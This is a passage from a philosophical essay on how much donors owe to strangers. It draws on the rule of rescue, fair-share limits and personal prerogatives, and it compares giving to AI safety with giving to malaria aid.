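The debunking argument is particularly weak against Lisa's case because the children she leaves behind are as vivid as any, so difficulty picturing the victims can't explain why readers excuse her for stopping. Her accumulated sacrifice is a much better explanation, and it applies to donors too.

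But the sceptic overstates the threat to our judgement about the pond. We reach the same judgement without the vividness, since the technician who saw only a warning light still had to let the suffocating person out. So the duty to save the child in the pond doesn't depend on seeing her. Vividness may make us quicker to act, and angrier with people who don't, without being the reason they are wrong.

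We can also keep the victim vivid and lower the odds of rescue. Suppose the passer-by clearly sees the child far out in a fast river, but has only a one-in-a-million chance of reaching her with his expensive rope, and throwing it would ruin it. Most people would understand if he kept the rope, though it would be painful to watch. So our hesitation about very unlikely rescues can't come only from not seeing the victims. A donor who feels little obligation to fund AI safety may be influenced by not seeing a victim, but she may also be responding to the low probability that her money will help. The debunking argument rules out only the first of these as an excuse.

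### The rule of rescue in health care

Health services face a version of this problem every day when they decide how to spend their budgets. The ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the phrase "rule of rescue" in 1986. Verweij (2015), in *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, defines it as the view that saving people in need here and now can justify great expense, even if society could prevent many more deaths by spending the money on prevention. For example, some patients with rare inherited diseases need enzyme treatment that can cost €350,000 a year for life.

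Following the rule can mean giving up much larger health benefits elsewhere. Health economists measure these benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, each equal to one year of life in full health. Everyone who needs kidney dialysis gets it, but Sean Sinclair (2021), in *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation*, quotes an estimate that a budget that buys 10 QALYs through dialysis would buy 1,197 through campaigns to help people stop smoking.

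Governments have struggled to ignore the rule. In the early 1990s, officials in Oregon ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness, and surgery for appendicitis ranked just below dental caps. The surgery saves almost everyone who would otherwise die, but caps cost so little that they scored as well. The plan failed. In 2005, a local health authority in Britain refused to pay for the breast cancer drug Herceptin for one patient, then gave way under public pressure after the health secretary questioned its decision. Four years later, NICE, the body that decides which treatments are worth their cost, relaxed its cost-effectiveness limit for drugs that extend the lives of patients with less than two years to live.

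Sympathy explains much of this preference, but Verweij doesn't think it can justify it. People sympathise more easily with a good-looking mother of two than with an unemployed single man who has few friends to speak up for him, and a fair health service shouldn't prefer her for that reason. He accepts that giving some priority to people we feel for may help keep sympathy alive, and that moral life would be worse without sympathy. That is a reason to indulge the feeling to some extent, but it doesn't show that identified patients have a stronger claim.

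A more principled defence comes from contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On this theory, we compare one person's complaint with another's and don't add up small complaints to outweigh a large one. The patient will die without the drug, while a healthy person without prevention misses only a small reduction in risk, so the patient seems to have the stronger complaint.

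Verweij objects that this works only from the *ex ante* point of view, before anyone knows whom prevention would save. Some of those healthy people will die because the money went on the drug. If we consider how things turn out, each of them has a complaint as serious as the patient's, and there are more of them. But counting complaints in this *ex post* way makes the theory absurdly cautious. A few people who never fly will die when aeroplanes fall on their houses, and their complaints would outweigh everyone else's interest in air travel. Verweij concludes that contractualists have no good way to exclude ex post complaints and can't defend the rule without doing so.

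He also points out that the ex ante defence makes too much depend on timing. Two patients may have the same disease and need the same drug. If a health service sets its budget in January, the patient who is already ill then has a strong claim on it, while the one who falls ill in March was only a statistic when the service decided.

The ex ante defence becomes even harder to accept when the danger threatens everybody. Suppose a country of 60 million people can either pay for one patient's treatment or reduce every citizen's risk of dying in some catastrophe by one in a thousand. Each citizen would gain far less from the second policy than the patient would from treatment. But the second policy would save 60,000 people in expectation, and a government would find it hard to justify choosing the treatment instead. Even people who would give the patient some priority would presumably not give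 her enough to outweigh that many expected deaths.

Sean Sinclair argues that being identified doesn't matter in itself. Panels in the British health service sometimes meet a patient before deciding whether to fund an unusual treatment. He imagines a panel that pays for one patient's drug and then writes rules that deny the same drug to a second patient with the same condition. If the panel explained that it had met only the first patient, the second would rightly feel cheated. The bioethicists McKie and Richardson similarly ask why people who are lucky or manipulative enough to attract the media should have a special claim.

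Yet Sinclair doesn't want to dismiss the public's reaction as irrational, so he looks for something else that rescue cases have in common. One candidate is a high risk of dying young. Trapped miners will almost certainly die if nobody gets them out, and most of them will have lived fewer years than the rest of us. Another is that their deaths would be sudden. People value the chance to settle their affairs and say goodbye, so an extra month is worth more to someone who has had no warning. On this account, being identified is only a rough sign that someone's situation has these features.

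One objection to favouring high-risk patients is that a health service would wait for people to become seriously ill and then treat them at greater cost, instead of screening them early. Sinclair answers that screening finds people who were at high risk all along, whether or not anyone knew it. This is a good answer for diseases whose causes doctors can detect. It also means that his principle protects many statistical victims, such as a child in a village with a lot of malaria, who runs a high risk of dying young even though no donor knows her name.

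The principle supports AI safety less strongly. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey considers an AI catastrophe by 2050 unlikely even if progress is rapid, and the danger is spread over everybody, from infants to people who have already lived long lives. An AI catastrophe would certainly kill many people young and without warning, but no group faces a risk from it as concentrated as that of miners trapped under a collapsed tunnel. If concentrated risk deserves extra weight, then some of the public's preference for rescue is justified, and it favours malaria nets over AI safety. How much extra weight it deserves is a separate question, and Sinclair's argument doesn't imply that it could outweigh a difference in numbers however large.

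### Biases for and against AI safety

AI safety can't show donors a victim like Rokia, because nobody can name or photograph a child who will die in an AI catastrophe. Given how small the effect of identifying a victim now appears, AI safety may lose fewer donations this way than its supporters imagine. The lack of visible success, which Verweij considers a problem for prevention in general, probably reduces donations more. Bekkers and colleagues found that donors give more when their gift is likelier to push a campaign over its target, but no AI safety group can say that the next $10,000 will complete the work of preventing a catastrophe.

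Scope insensitivity also makes preventing a global catastrophe less moving. The main appeal of prevention is the number of people it would save, but people who would pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000 are unlikely to feel the difference between a million deaths and eight billion. If they also think mainly of immediate deaths, as Schubert and colleagues' participants did, they will give little weight to everything that extinction would prevent.

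Other biases favour AI safety. Paul Slovic, one of the researchers behind the Rokia experiments, found in earlier work that people are especially afraid of hazards that seem uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, new and poorly understood, which is why many feared nuclear power far more than experts did. AI fits this description well, whereas malaria is old, familiar and slightly dull to people who aren't at risk of catching it. Decades of films about murderous machines have also made the danger from AI easy to imagine, and dangers that come easily to mind tend to seem more likely than they are.

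The preference for saving a large proportion of a group may even draw people towards preventing extinction. A person who prevents extinction saves 100 per cent of humanity, whereas a malaria donor saves a few children out of the millions who need help. Someone who gives to AI safety partly for this reason makes the same mistake as the people who preferred to save 4,500 out of 11,000, unless she has also considered how unlikely she is to succeed.

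Appeals about one victim have tended to raise more money than statistics, but studies of support for public policies have found that statistics persuade people more. If that holds up, the lack of an identifiable victim matters less when seeking support for laws on AI than when seeking donations to a research group.

Nobody knows the net effect of these influences, and it may vary from person to person. A software engineer who has read a lot about rogue AI may find the danger more vivid than malaria. Her sense of urgency is then open to the same suspicion as the feelings of someone who gives only to children whose photographs they have seen. Vividness can also distort which dangers she worries about. A machine that turns on its makers is a far better story than a faulty program in a power grid, but forecasters expect smaller AI disasters to look more like the faulty program.

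## How much is owed when most others do nothing?

Most people who could afford to help the very poor give them little or nothing, and far fewer give anything to AI safety. Those who do give may wonder whether they owe only what they would owe if everyone gave, or must also make up for the people who don't. Philosophers call this situation partial compliance, and Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory* surveys recent attempts to work out what morality requires of people when others often ignore it.

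### The five-pound argument

Singer considered an argument that he need give only £5 to the Bengal Relief Fund. Its premises are that the refugees would have enough food, shelter and medical care if everyone in circumstances like his gave £5, and that he has no reason to give more than anyone else in those circumstances.

The sums are plausible. If about 93 million people had each given £5, they would have covered the £464 million that the nine million refugees needed for a year. That is about £52 per refugee, so one £5 gift would have supported one person for about five weeks.

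Singer replies, in the essay that Giving What We Can reproduces, that the argument draws an unconditional conclusion from a hypothetical premise. It shows only that he would owe no more than £5 if everyone else gave £5, but they weren't. If one in ten of those 93 million people had paid, the fund could have supported 900,000 refugees, and more than eight million would have been left with nothing. A donor who had already given £5 could still have saved some of them by giving more.

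One might object that if everyone followed Singer's own view and gave until they were nearly as poor as the refugees, the fund would receive far more than it could use, and much of the sacrifice would be pointless. Singer answers that this could happen only if everyone gave at about the same time without expecting the others to. People who give later can see how much the fund still needs, and people who can predict other gifts may take them into account. So he agrees that we owe less when others give and more when they don't.

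### Murphy's limit

The philosopher Liam Murphy accepts that other people's gifts can reduce what we owe, but denies that their failure to give can increase it. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy (2000) argues that utilitarianism's demands are objectionable because they are unfair to the people who comply, not because they are extreme. Any moral theory can be very demanding in bad circumstances. An American parent with a chronically ill child and no health insurance may have to take the best-paid job available, however dull. Someone ordered to cooperate with a murderous regime may have to flee or die instead.

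DiGiovanni (2012), in *Against Collective Consequentialism*, quotes Murphy's statement of the fair-share view: "Demands on an agent under partial compliance should not exceed what they would be" if everyone complied from now on. He explains how to apply it in three steps. First, a donor imagines a world in which everyone does what they should to help others. Second, she estimates how well off she would be in that world. Third, in the actual world, she does whatever helps others most without making herself worse off than that.

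Murphy's limit applies to how much a person must sacrifice, not to how many people she helps, and it can be high. If preventing a disaster would take half of everyone's income, her fair share is half of hers, so Murphy's view doesn't support objecting to a demand merely because it is large.

### The stranger who walks away

DiGiovanni tests the principle with a second child in the pond. You and a stranger could each save one child at the cost of a pair of shoes, but the stranger walks away. You can easily save both children. Since your share was one child, it seems Murphy would let you leave the other to drown.

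Murphy can partly defend the view by saying that your shoes are already ruined once you are in the water, so you must carry out the second rescue if it costs nothing more. DiGiovanni responds with a case in which you are also wearing an expensive watch. You are holding the first child in your right hand and can reach the second only with your left, which will ruin the watch. The second rescue now costs more than your share.

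Murphy could also point out that your share covers everything you owe to people in need, not just the child in this pond. Few of us have given so much that losing a watch would take us over our share. But some people have, and his view has the awkward implication that they don't have to ruin a watch to save the child.

Sønderholm and Mainz (2021), in *Why some defenders of positive duties serve a bad theoretical cocktail*, describe a doctor, Julia, who has already given 10 per cent more this year than a proposed limit on aid requires. She stops at a deserted petrol station and sees a mother whose baby will die within fifteen minutes without water. A machine sells bottles for a dollar, which Julia has but the mother doesn't. Julia buys a Coke and drives away. Sønderholm and Mainz apply the same case to a limit based on fair shares, and conclude that anyone who accepts such a limit is hardly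 better off than someone who denies that we have any duty to help strangers.

That conclusion is too broad, because it holds only for limits beyond which no further sacrifice, however small, can be obligatory. Pummer thinks past gifts only strengthen the excuse that a new sacrifice provides. On that view, losing a dollar is still far too weak an excuse for letting a baby die. The story is a strong objection to a fixed limit like Murphy's.

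The fair-share view also makes too much depend on the stranger's reasons. Suppose he stays out of the water because he can't swim. You would then have to save both children even under full compliance, so your share is two. If he can swim but doesn't care, your share is one. The second child is in the same danger either way, and it is hard to see why her claim on you should be weaker because the stranger is callous rather than unable to swim.

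Pummer uses two cases to test whether the presence of other people matters. In Alone, only you can save a stranger. In Many, plenty of other people could also do it but won't. He doesn't think this difference affects whether you must help. Garrett Cullity similarly argues that the second child desperately needs help and you can easily give it, which would be reason enough to help her if you had found her alone.

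### Whom is it unfair to?

Defenders of fair shares can reply that the critics overlook what is fair to the rescuers. In *Taking up the slack*, Miller (2013) considers cases where many agents can avert a harm by acting together and can divide the responsibility fairly. Miller thinks that when one of them shirks, his share of the responsibility remains his and doesn't pass to those who have already done theirs. The philosopher L. J. Cohen also worries that people have less reason to do their part if they know that someone with a more tender conscience will make up for their failure.

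Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees that doing more than one's share is unfair, but blames the people who shirk, not the principle that requires others to step in. The stranger at the pond wrongs the child he should have saved, and he also wrongs you by dumping his burden on you. You can resent him and still have a duty to save the second child.

On this account, the stranger keeps his responsibility even though you acquire one too, which answers Miller's concern. The temptation Cohen describes remains, but the stranger has no moral excuse for giving in to it, because relying on your conscience makes his conduct worse.

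In a real case from 2013, a boat carrying roughly five hundred migrants from Libya caught fire and sank near the Italian island of Lampedusa, and more than three hundred of them died. Italy began a naval rescue programme, Mare Nostrum, which saved some 200,000 people in a year. Because of the cost, Italy asked the rest of the European Union for help. The EU's border agency replaced the programme with its own, which critics accused of concentrating on border control. Italy had a fair complaint against its neighbours, but that would have been a poor reason for a captain to sail past a sinking boat.

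How far unfairness can excuse a rescuer is less clear when the rescues go on for years. Joe Horton thinks the objection to doing other people's share grows with the amount one has to do, and that this objection and the rescuer's sacrifice can together eventually outweigh the duty to rescue. Anja Karnein thinks instead that the unfairness affects what the shirkers owe the rescuer, such as the price of a new watch, but not what the rescuer owes the victims. Finley is inclined to agree with her.

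Karnein's position seems better. Suppose two women have each given away $100,000. One lives among people too poor to give, the other among rich neighbours who refuse. The second woman has more to resent, but her sacrifice is no larger, and a child whom another $5,000 would save needs the money just as much. If she may stop giving, it is because of how much she has already given, so the first woman may stop too.

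### What would a fair share be?

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that ending extreme poverty would cost a dollar a day for each of the roughly 800 million people who live in it. The total would be $292 billion a year, or about $300 each if a billion affluent people split it equally. The true cost could be several times higher, since getting money to people costs money and poverty has causes that money alone won't remove. But even if it were five times as high, a woman who earns $60,000 a year and gives a tenth of it would be paying about four times her share.

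An annual AI safety budget of $10 billion, far more than donors now provide, would come to $10 each if divided among the same billion people. The table shows what each contributor would have to pay to cover the whole cost if the others paid nothing.

| People who contribute | Extreme poverty, $300 billion a year | AI safety, $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| All one billion | $300 | $10 |
| One in ten | $3,000 | $100 |
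| One in a hundred | $30,000 | $1,000 |
| One in a thousand | $300,000 | $10,000 |

If only one affluent person in a hundred helps, hardly any of those helpers can afford to take up all the slack on poverty, and the cost will excuse them from trying. On AI safety, they could take up all the slack for $1,000 a year each. On these assumptions, a contributor to AI safety who stops at $10, their share if all affluent people helped, can't plausibly say that the next $10 is too much to ask. Their case for stopping therefore has to rest more on fairness than it would with poverty.

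Equal shares aren't fair, because $300 means more to a shop assistant than to a billionaire. Sønderholm and Mainz describe a sliding scale that Singer proposed in *The Life You Can Save*. People who earn less than about $105,000 owe nothing on this scale, while someone who earns $20 million should give about $5.6 million. Singer may have meant it only as a standard that people might actually meet, since he asks for much more elsewhere in the book. But the scale shows how much an ordinary earner's "fair share" depends on what we expect from the rich.

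Dividing the cost of AI safety among all affluent people also ignores who creates the danger. Perhaps the companies that build powerful AI systems should pay for making them safe. If so, a donor's fair share might be nothing, and every dollar she gave would go toward the companies' share. She could fairly accuse them of burden dumping. But a child who was pushed into a pond has the same claim on a passer-by as one who slipped, so the companies' guilt doesn't settle what the donor should do if they won't pay.

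### People who can do the work

Money won't make AI systems safe without people who have the skills to do the work. Suppose the $10 billion pays for 40,000 researchers and engineers at $250,000 each, including their equipment. If 400,000 people could do the work well, an equal share for each would be four years of a forty-year working life. If only 80,000 could, each would owe twenty years.

These shares are much larger than $10, but they are a poor measure of sacrifice, since a well-paid researcher who likes the work may give up nothing. Training 400,000 people and replacing each of them after four years would also be wasteful. It would be more sensible for those who are good at the research and enjoy it to make a career of it, and for everyone else to pay their salaries. Some skilled people would then owe many years of work and others only money, but no one would have to bear a much heavier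 burden than anyone else.

If too few of the willing researchers come forward, it becomes harder to say whether others must take up the slack. A reluctant mathematician might be asked to give up the subject he loves because another, who would hardly have minded moving, prefers a job in advertising. Money can't fully make up for this unfairness, and Horton's idea that unfairness adds to the weight of a sacrifice is most attractive in cases like this. But what the mathematician would lose already gives him a strong excuse, whatever the reason for the shortage.

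### When most of a wall protects nobody

In poverty relief, a gift tends to do more good when few others give, because the cheapest ways to save lives are still short of money. The £52 that kept a Bengali refugee alive for a year would have done so even if nobody else had given. Giving more to make up for others' inaction always achieves something, because even partial relief helps someone.

Preventing a catastrophe may be more like building a flood wall. A village of a hundred households needs a wall a hundred metres long, and each household is responsible for one metre. If only ten build their share, the river still floods everyone, including those ten. If ninety-nine build theirs, water still gets through the gap, but whoever fills that last metre protects the whole village.

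Now suppose that AI safety works like this, and that $10 billion will prevent a catastrophe while any smaller sum will achieve nothing. Nine hundred million people have each paid their $10. The other hundred million refuse, leaving a gap of $1 billion. The contributors could close it by paying another $1.11 each. According to the fair-share view, beneficence doesn't require them to, even if eight billion people will otherwise die. They would have a strong selfish reason to pay, since they are among the eight billion, but it is very hard to believe that their duties to others don't also require the extra $1.11.

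When the fund is far below the threshold, the argument leads to the opposite conclusion. If only ten million people have paid $10 each, the fund holds $100 million and needs a hundred times as much. One contributor who doubles her gift, or even multiplies it by a thousand, saves nobody. Singer's principle doesn't require her to give more, because it covers only what is in our power to prevent. Her original $10 doesn't help either, so the low level of support casts doubt on the duty to pay even a fair share.

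In practice, nobody knows where the threshold is, and this changes the calculation. Suppose that a catastrophe is coming unless people prevent it. Let *G* be the amount other people give, *d* a donor's own gift, and *F*(*x*) the probability that a total of *x* is enough. Her gift raises the chance of success by

*F*(*G* + *d*) − *F*(*G*).

If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and $20 billion, a gift of $1,000 raises the chance of reaching it by one in 20 million, whether the others have given $100 million or $10 billion. When they give less, the whole effort is less likely to succeed, but her gift is just as useful. If the threshold must lie between $8 billion and $12 billion, her gift adds nothing when the others give $2 billion, but it raises the chance by one in 4 million when they give $9 billion. So a threshold makes small efforts pointless only when we can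 be confident that the total will fall short.

Such confidence seems unjustified for much safety research. A small team might find the one flaw that matters, and if that discovery can protect everyone, a few people can make up for the inaction of the rest. Other precautions require everyone to take part. If every company has to test its systems properly and one refuses, its competitors can't make its systems safe by testing their own twice. Those who want to do more then have to put pressure on the company that refuses, or on the government that could compel it.

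Some ordinary rescues also need more than one person. The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of the young footballers rescued from a flooded cave in Thailand, and suggests that when nobody can carry out a rescue alone, the duty must fall on an organisation or other group. That leaves open what a person should do when no group has formed.

Finley discusses a case in which a man has been poisoned and the antidote has two ingredients, neither of which works alone. Jones has one and Smith has the other. Smith won't part with his because he likes its colour. Jones offers hers and pleads with him, but he still refuses, and the man dies. Smith, not Jones, is responsible for the death. If neither had offered, Finley thinks both would have been responsible. Each had a reason to be willing to help, even though neither could have saved the man alone.

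Someone who faces a threshold that is out of reach can show the same willingness without wasting her money by promising to give $1,000 only if a million others do. This works well for a flood wall, because the builder can say how many metres are missing. It works less well for AI safety, where no organiser knows what sum will be enough, so a donor may do better to pay for something useful now or to spend her time persuading others to join. Persuading others can take far more of her time than her fair share of the building would have. Murphy's limit would let her stop after doing that much, even if a few more evenings of knocking on doors would have got the wall built.

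## Can the right to live one's own life hold when billions of lives are at stake?

Murphy's fair-share limit excuses a donor from doing other people's share, but her own share could still be large. Many people think she has a more basic excuse, that her life is hers to live. That excuse is hardest to defend when a catastrophe could kill everyone.

### George and the laboratory

Bernard Williams gave an influential argument for the right to live one's own life in 1973, as an objection to utilitarianism. One of his examples appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*. George, a chemist who strongly objects to chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job at a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the laboratory will hire someone more enthusiastic about the work, so George could slow it down by accepting. Utilitarianism therefore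 implies that he ought to accept, which Williams thought absurd. He argued that requiring a man to drop his deepest commitments whenever they conflict with the sum of everyone's interests stops him from acting on his own convictions, and is therefore an attack on his integrity.

George thinks it would be wrong for anyone to take the job, so his case isn't only about demands that ask too much. A programmer who believes that nobody should build superintelligent AI would be in a similar position if friends urged him to make it slightly safer by joining a company that was building it. The donor, by contrast, has no objection to funding AI safety and would simply rather spend the money on her house and her cello lessons. A demand can also seem excessive without threatening anyone's deepest commitments, as a rule against ever spending an evening in front of the television would.

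Scheffler (1994) reworked the argument in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, first published in 1982. He pointed out that almost every moral view except complete egoism requires people to give up their own projects if things get bad enough for everyone else. If that requirement undermined integrity, nearly all moral views would undermine it. Scheffler thought the real problem was that consequentialism lets people give their friends, children and work only as much time and energy as the impartial value of these things justifies, even though people care about them far more than an impartial observer would.

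Scheffler's version is easier to defend than Williams's, but it gives the donor less protection. It allows her to give her own projects extra weight without guaranteeing that they will outweigh billions of lives.

### Putting a number on the permission

Scheffler's agent-centred prerogative lets each person count her own interests a certain number of times more heavily than other people's. Let *C* be what helping would cost her, *G* the good she would forgo by refusing, and *M* the extra weight she may give herself. Then she may refuse if

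*G* ≤ *M* × *C*.

This is only a permission, so someone who wants to sacrifice everything for strangers may do so. Scheffler considered a simpler arrangement in which people do as much good as they can half the time and whatever they like the other half. He rejected it because it would split each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and the egoist could do anything at all. Cullity is more sympathetic to dividing one's time. He thinks someone who met people in mortal danger everywhere she went could perhaps save lives in the mornings and keep the afternoons for herself.

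Take the donor who could give away $200,000 over her life. Suppose that losing the money would make her life worse by a fiftieth of what a whole life is worth to her, so *C* is 0.02 lives, and suppose that *M* is 10,000. Her limit is

10,000 × 0.02 = 200 lives.

The prerogative lets her keep the money if its best use is malaria nets, which would save about 40 people. Under the same prerogative, she must give it if the best use is AI safety, because on the earlier illustrative figures her gift would save an expected 1,600 people.

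The estimate of 1,600 lives depends on the assumption that $1 billion of safety work cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If it cuts the risk by 0.0125 percentage points or less, her gift saves at most 200 people in expectation, and she may refuse to give to AI safety too.

An *M* of 10,000 is also far above the weights of up to ten that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to illustrate Scheffler's view. At ten, the donor may refuse only if her gift would save no more than a fifth of a life, so she has to give to aid as well. To excuse her from saving 40 people, *M* must be at least 2,000, but a weight that large has an implausible result at the pond. If $200,000 is worth 0.02 of a life to the passer-by too, then $5,000 is worth 0.0005, and 2,000 times that is one life, so he could let the child drown to save a $5,000 watch. If *M* is 10,000, he could do it to save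 a $1,000 phone.

The weight could instead grow with the size of the sacrifice. Someone might be free to avoid a headache only if the benefit to others is less than five times as great, but free to keep her legs if it is less than twenty or thirty times as great. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) defends a prerogative in which reasons aren't simply proportional to the size of the sacrifice, and Pummer also thinks larger sacrifices may have disproportionate weight. The passer-by must then give up his phone, but the donor may still have a strong excuse for keeping $200,000, provided we add up her gifts instead of judging each separately.

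Another problem is that the formula applies to harming people as well as to failing to help them. If an executive would lose 0.02 of a life by delaying an unsafe AI system, an *M* of 10,000 would permit him to release it even if it killed 200 people. A believable prerogative has to exclude such cases, so it can excuse a donor who doesn't pay for safety but not a company that creates the danger for its own profit.

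### Kagan's demand for a reason

Kagan complains in *Does consequentialism demand too much?* that most philosophers assume people may do less than the best but don't defend the assumption. He argues that it isn't enough for this permission to seem right, and that anyone who believes in it has to explain where it comes from.

Kagan examines three explanations and finds them all inadequate. David Heyd held that reasons to promote human welfare and reasons to pursue one's own ends can't be measured on a common scale. Thomas Nagel held that a desire someone adopts, such as the desire to climb a mountain, gives a reason to that person but not to everyone else. Scheffler held that people naturally see the world from their own point of view as well as an impartial one, and that morality should reflect this.

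Scheffler's explanation seems incomplete. People also naturally care more about those who look like them, but morality shouldn't give that tendency extra weight. Other philosophers argue that our time, bodies and money wouldn't really be ours if we had to give them up whenever someone else would benefit slightly more. This argument is more convincing because it explains why the permission lets a person keep her own resources but not take anyone else's. Kagan suspects that such arguments only restate the permission in grander terms.

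His challenge is less damaging to someone who reasons from the drowning-child case. Singer's argument also relies on a judgement that most people accept without a deeper explanation, and the judgement that one needn't give up both legs for a stranger is about as secure. But we can't infer from either judgement how large *M* is, or whether it has any limit.

### Ten thousand trillion people

Any finite *M* is outweighed if enough lives are at stake, but at most eight billion are if we count only people alive today. A person who could certainly save everyone else by dying may refuse only if *M* is about eight billion, and few people would want to claim a number that high.

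The weight a person gives her own life has to be far higher if future generations count. In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen (2020) supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and always has at least a billion people, so at least ten thousand trillion (10<sup>16</sup>) people could still live. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth as much as saving a hundred million people. A person who refused to give her life for that reduction would have to value herself more than a hundred million times as highly as a stranger.

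The same assumption transforms the donor's position. Her gift had a one in five million chance of preventing extinction.

| Use of her $200,000 | Expected lives | *M* she needs to keep the money |
|---|---|---|
| Aid | 40 | 2,000 |
| AI safety, counting people alive today | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| AI safety, counting 10<sup>16</sup> future people | 2 billion | 100 billion |

If she has overestimated her chance of success by a factor of a thousand, she may keep the money when only living people count, but she still needs an *M* of 100 million to keep it when future people count too.

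Mogensen objects to accepting an enormous *M* because of what else it would permit. If a person may count her own life *M* times as much as anyone else's, she may refuse any risk of death of *n*/*M* or more, even when taking it would certainly save *n* people. Bostrom's larger estimates of the future give a 1 per cent probability to space settlement and minds running on computers. On those estimates, *M* would have to exceed 10<sup>20</sup> to excuse her from dying for a minuscule reduction in the risk of losing that future. Mogensen finds it incredible that she could then also let all eight billion people die to avoid a risk of death of about one in 12 billion, which is much lower than the risk from driving a mile.

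Fair shares don't help either. Mogensen uses a simple economic model in which each generation consumes some of what it inherits and invests the rest for later ones. To produce the most welfare overall, it should save roughly this proportion of its output:

(*r* − *δ*)/(*ηr*).

Here *r* is the return on investment, *δ* is the chance of extinction in each period, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If *r* is 4 per cent, *δ* is 0.1 per cent and *η* is 1, people save 97.5 per cent of their income. The model is crude, but in a more realistic version from the 1960s people still save up to half their income.

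In the model, everyone already does their part. When others also give to the poor, each person can give less. But full cooperation increases what we must do for future generations, because savings do more good if later generations keep investing them, and preventing extinction this century does more good if later generations are careful too. Our ancestors' recklessness doesn't excuse us either, because Murphy limits our duty only to what we would owe if everyone complied from now on.

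Economists can lower the savings rate by raising *η*, which gives less weight to making rich descendants richer. But a higher *η* also increases what people owe to the poor today. If *η* is 2, someone who consumes $36,000 a year must give up as much as half of it to prevent a 1 per cent fall in the consumption of someone who lives on $360.

These results depend on counting lost future lives roughly as deaths. For a donor who thinks that people who will never exist don't need rescuing, the demand is based on 1,600 expected lives instead of two billion, which is still enough to override an *M* of 10,000.

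### Do very high stakes cancel the permission?

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that personal prerogatives give way when enough is at stake, even if consequentialism is false. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When an enormous amount of good is at stake, the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, and doing the most good would break no serious moral rule, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
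2. The most important decisions people face today are like this.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

They point out that the first premise closely resembles Singer's moderate principle. They support the premise with examples such as wartime, when people plausibly lose the freedom to buy luxuries, live with their families and even avoid serious danger. Their principle allows for some permissions that no stakes can override, perhaps including permission to save one's own child.

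The comparison with war is persuasive, though a government at war can usually spread the burden, and most wars end within a few years. The harder question is whether a donor's loss is "comparatively minor". Greaves and MacAskill are most confident about people who have already decided how much to give and only have to choose where. They are less sure how much anyone must give, which is what the donor wants to know.

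Mogensen (2019), in *Staking our future*, questions whether high stakes imply a duty. It might be better for a woman to delay conceiving so that she has a child with a better life, but she isn't obliged to wait. Benefits to people who don't yet exist can therefore justify an act without making it obligatory. This is a good reason to doubt that the interests of trillions of possible people can override the donor's prerogative. But it doesn't weaken the claims of people like Maya, who is alive now and would die in the catastrophe.

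The philosopher David Sobel is suspicious of the complaint that a morality demands too much. If the donor may keep her $200,000, 40 people die, and they lose far more than she would have lost by giving. Calling only her loss a demand assumes that her claim to keep the money is stronger than their claim to be helped. Mogensen was once impressed by this point, but he thinks it fails for the distant future. If nobody works to improve that future, the people who live then usually can't complain, because otherwise different people would have existed. But poor people alive today lose out if donors turn their attention to later centuries. Mogensen thinks this makes utilitarianism less plausible.

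### Caps, long shots and freedom

An absolute cap on what morality requires could protect the donor. Perhaps nobody can ever have a duty to let themselves be tortured to death, however many people it would save. Scheffler left open whether some sacrifices are too great to require, whatever is at stake. But a cap that high doesn't help a donor who would lose only a fiftieth of a life, and Greaves and MacAskill think that most people in rich countries are nowhere near any plausible cap. Sønderholm and Mainz object that a cap low enough to protect her would also allow her to let a baby die rather than give it a dollar's worth of water.

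Even a high cap on sacrifice is hard to apply to risk. People may have no duty to die for others and still have a duty to take some risk of dying, since even wading into a pond to save a child carries a small one. But small risks add up. A lifeguard who accepts a one in 1,000 risk of death every week for twenty years has about a 65 per cent chance of dying. Anyone who defends a cap therefore has to say whether it applies to each risk separately or to all of them together.

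The donor could also discount her small chance of success before she applies *M*. Ignoring the chance altogether would free her, but it would raise the difficulties that come with any threshold. A milder discount would be enough, since dividing 1,600 by eight brings it down to her limit of 200. It isn't reckless to think an unlikely rescue should count for an eighth of its expected value, and Pummer's concession about Risky Diffusion suggests the same. If she also counted the 10<sup>16</sup> future people, she would have to divide by ten million, which is hardly different from ignoring the chance.

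This response works for individuals but not for governments. Greaves and MacAskill grant that a single donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe may be too small for ordinary expected-value reasoning, but they think a whole society's chance is large enough. Being free to refuse a charity therefore doesn't entitle a donor to evade the taxes that pay for safety work.

Pummer's permissions based on autonomy don't depend on how much worse off the helper would be. Someone who would be just as happy in safety research loses nothing by switching, so his *C* is zero and Scheffler's formula requires him to change careers. On Pummer's view, he still has some claim to choose his own work. That claim wouldn't justify refusing to press a button that would save everyone, and hardly anyone would defend his refusal if ten years of his work were certain to save eight billion people. The claim is much stronger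 if his work has only a very small chance of saving them. Autonomy is a better reason to refuse a career than to refuse a donation, because a career takes up far more of one's life.

Finally, if an argument implies something incredible, such as that people must die to reduce the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, that is reason to suspect that one of its premises is false. Parfit thought we should give up the assumption that we must always do whatever produces the most good. A reader might just as well deny that creating people has value or that tiny chances deserve their full weight. But the case based on 1,600 living people assumes only that their deaths would be bad, that a small chance of preventing them counts for something, and that a person's own interests don't have unlimited weight. Each of these assumptions is hard to reject, so a donor who wants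 to resist the conclusion would do better to question the estimate of what safety work achieves.

### A duty and a complaint

In *But I've Got My Own Life to Live*, Koltonski takes the right to live one's own life seriously but doesn't use it to reduce the duty to help. He thinks Singer could be correct about how much we owe, and that it could still be unjust that we owe so much. In that case, the people responsible for the situation wrong the rescuer as well as the victims.

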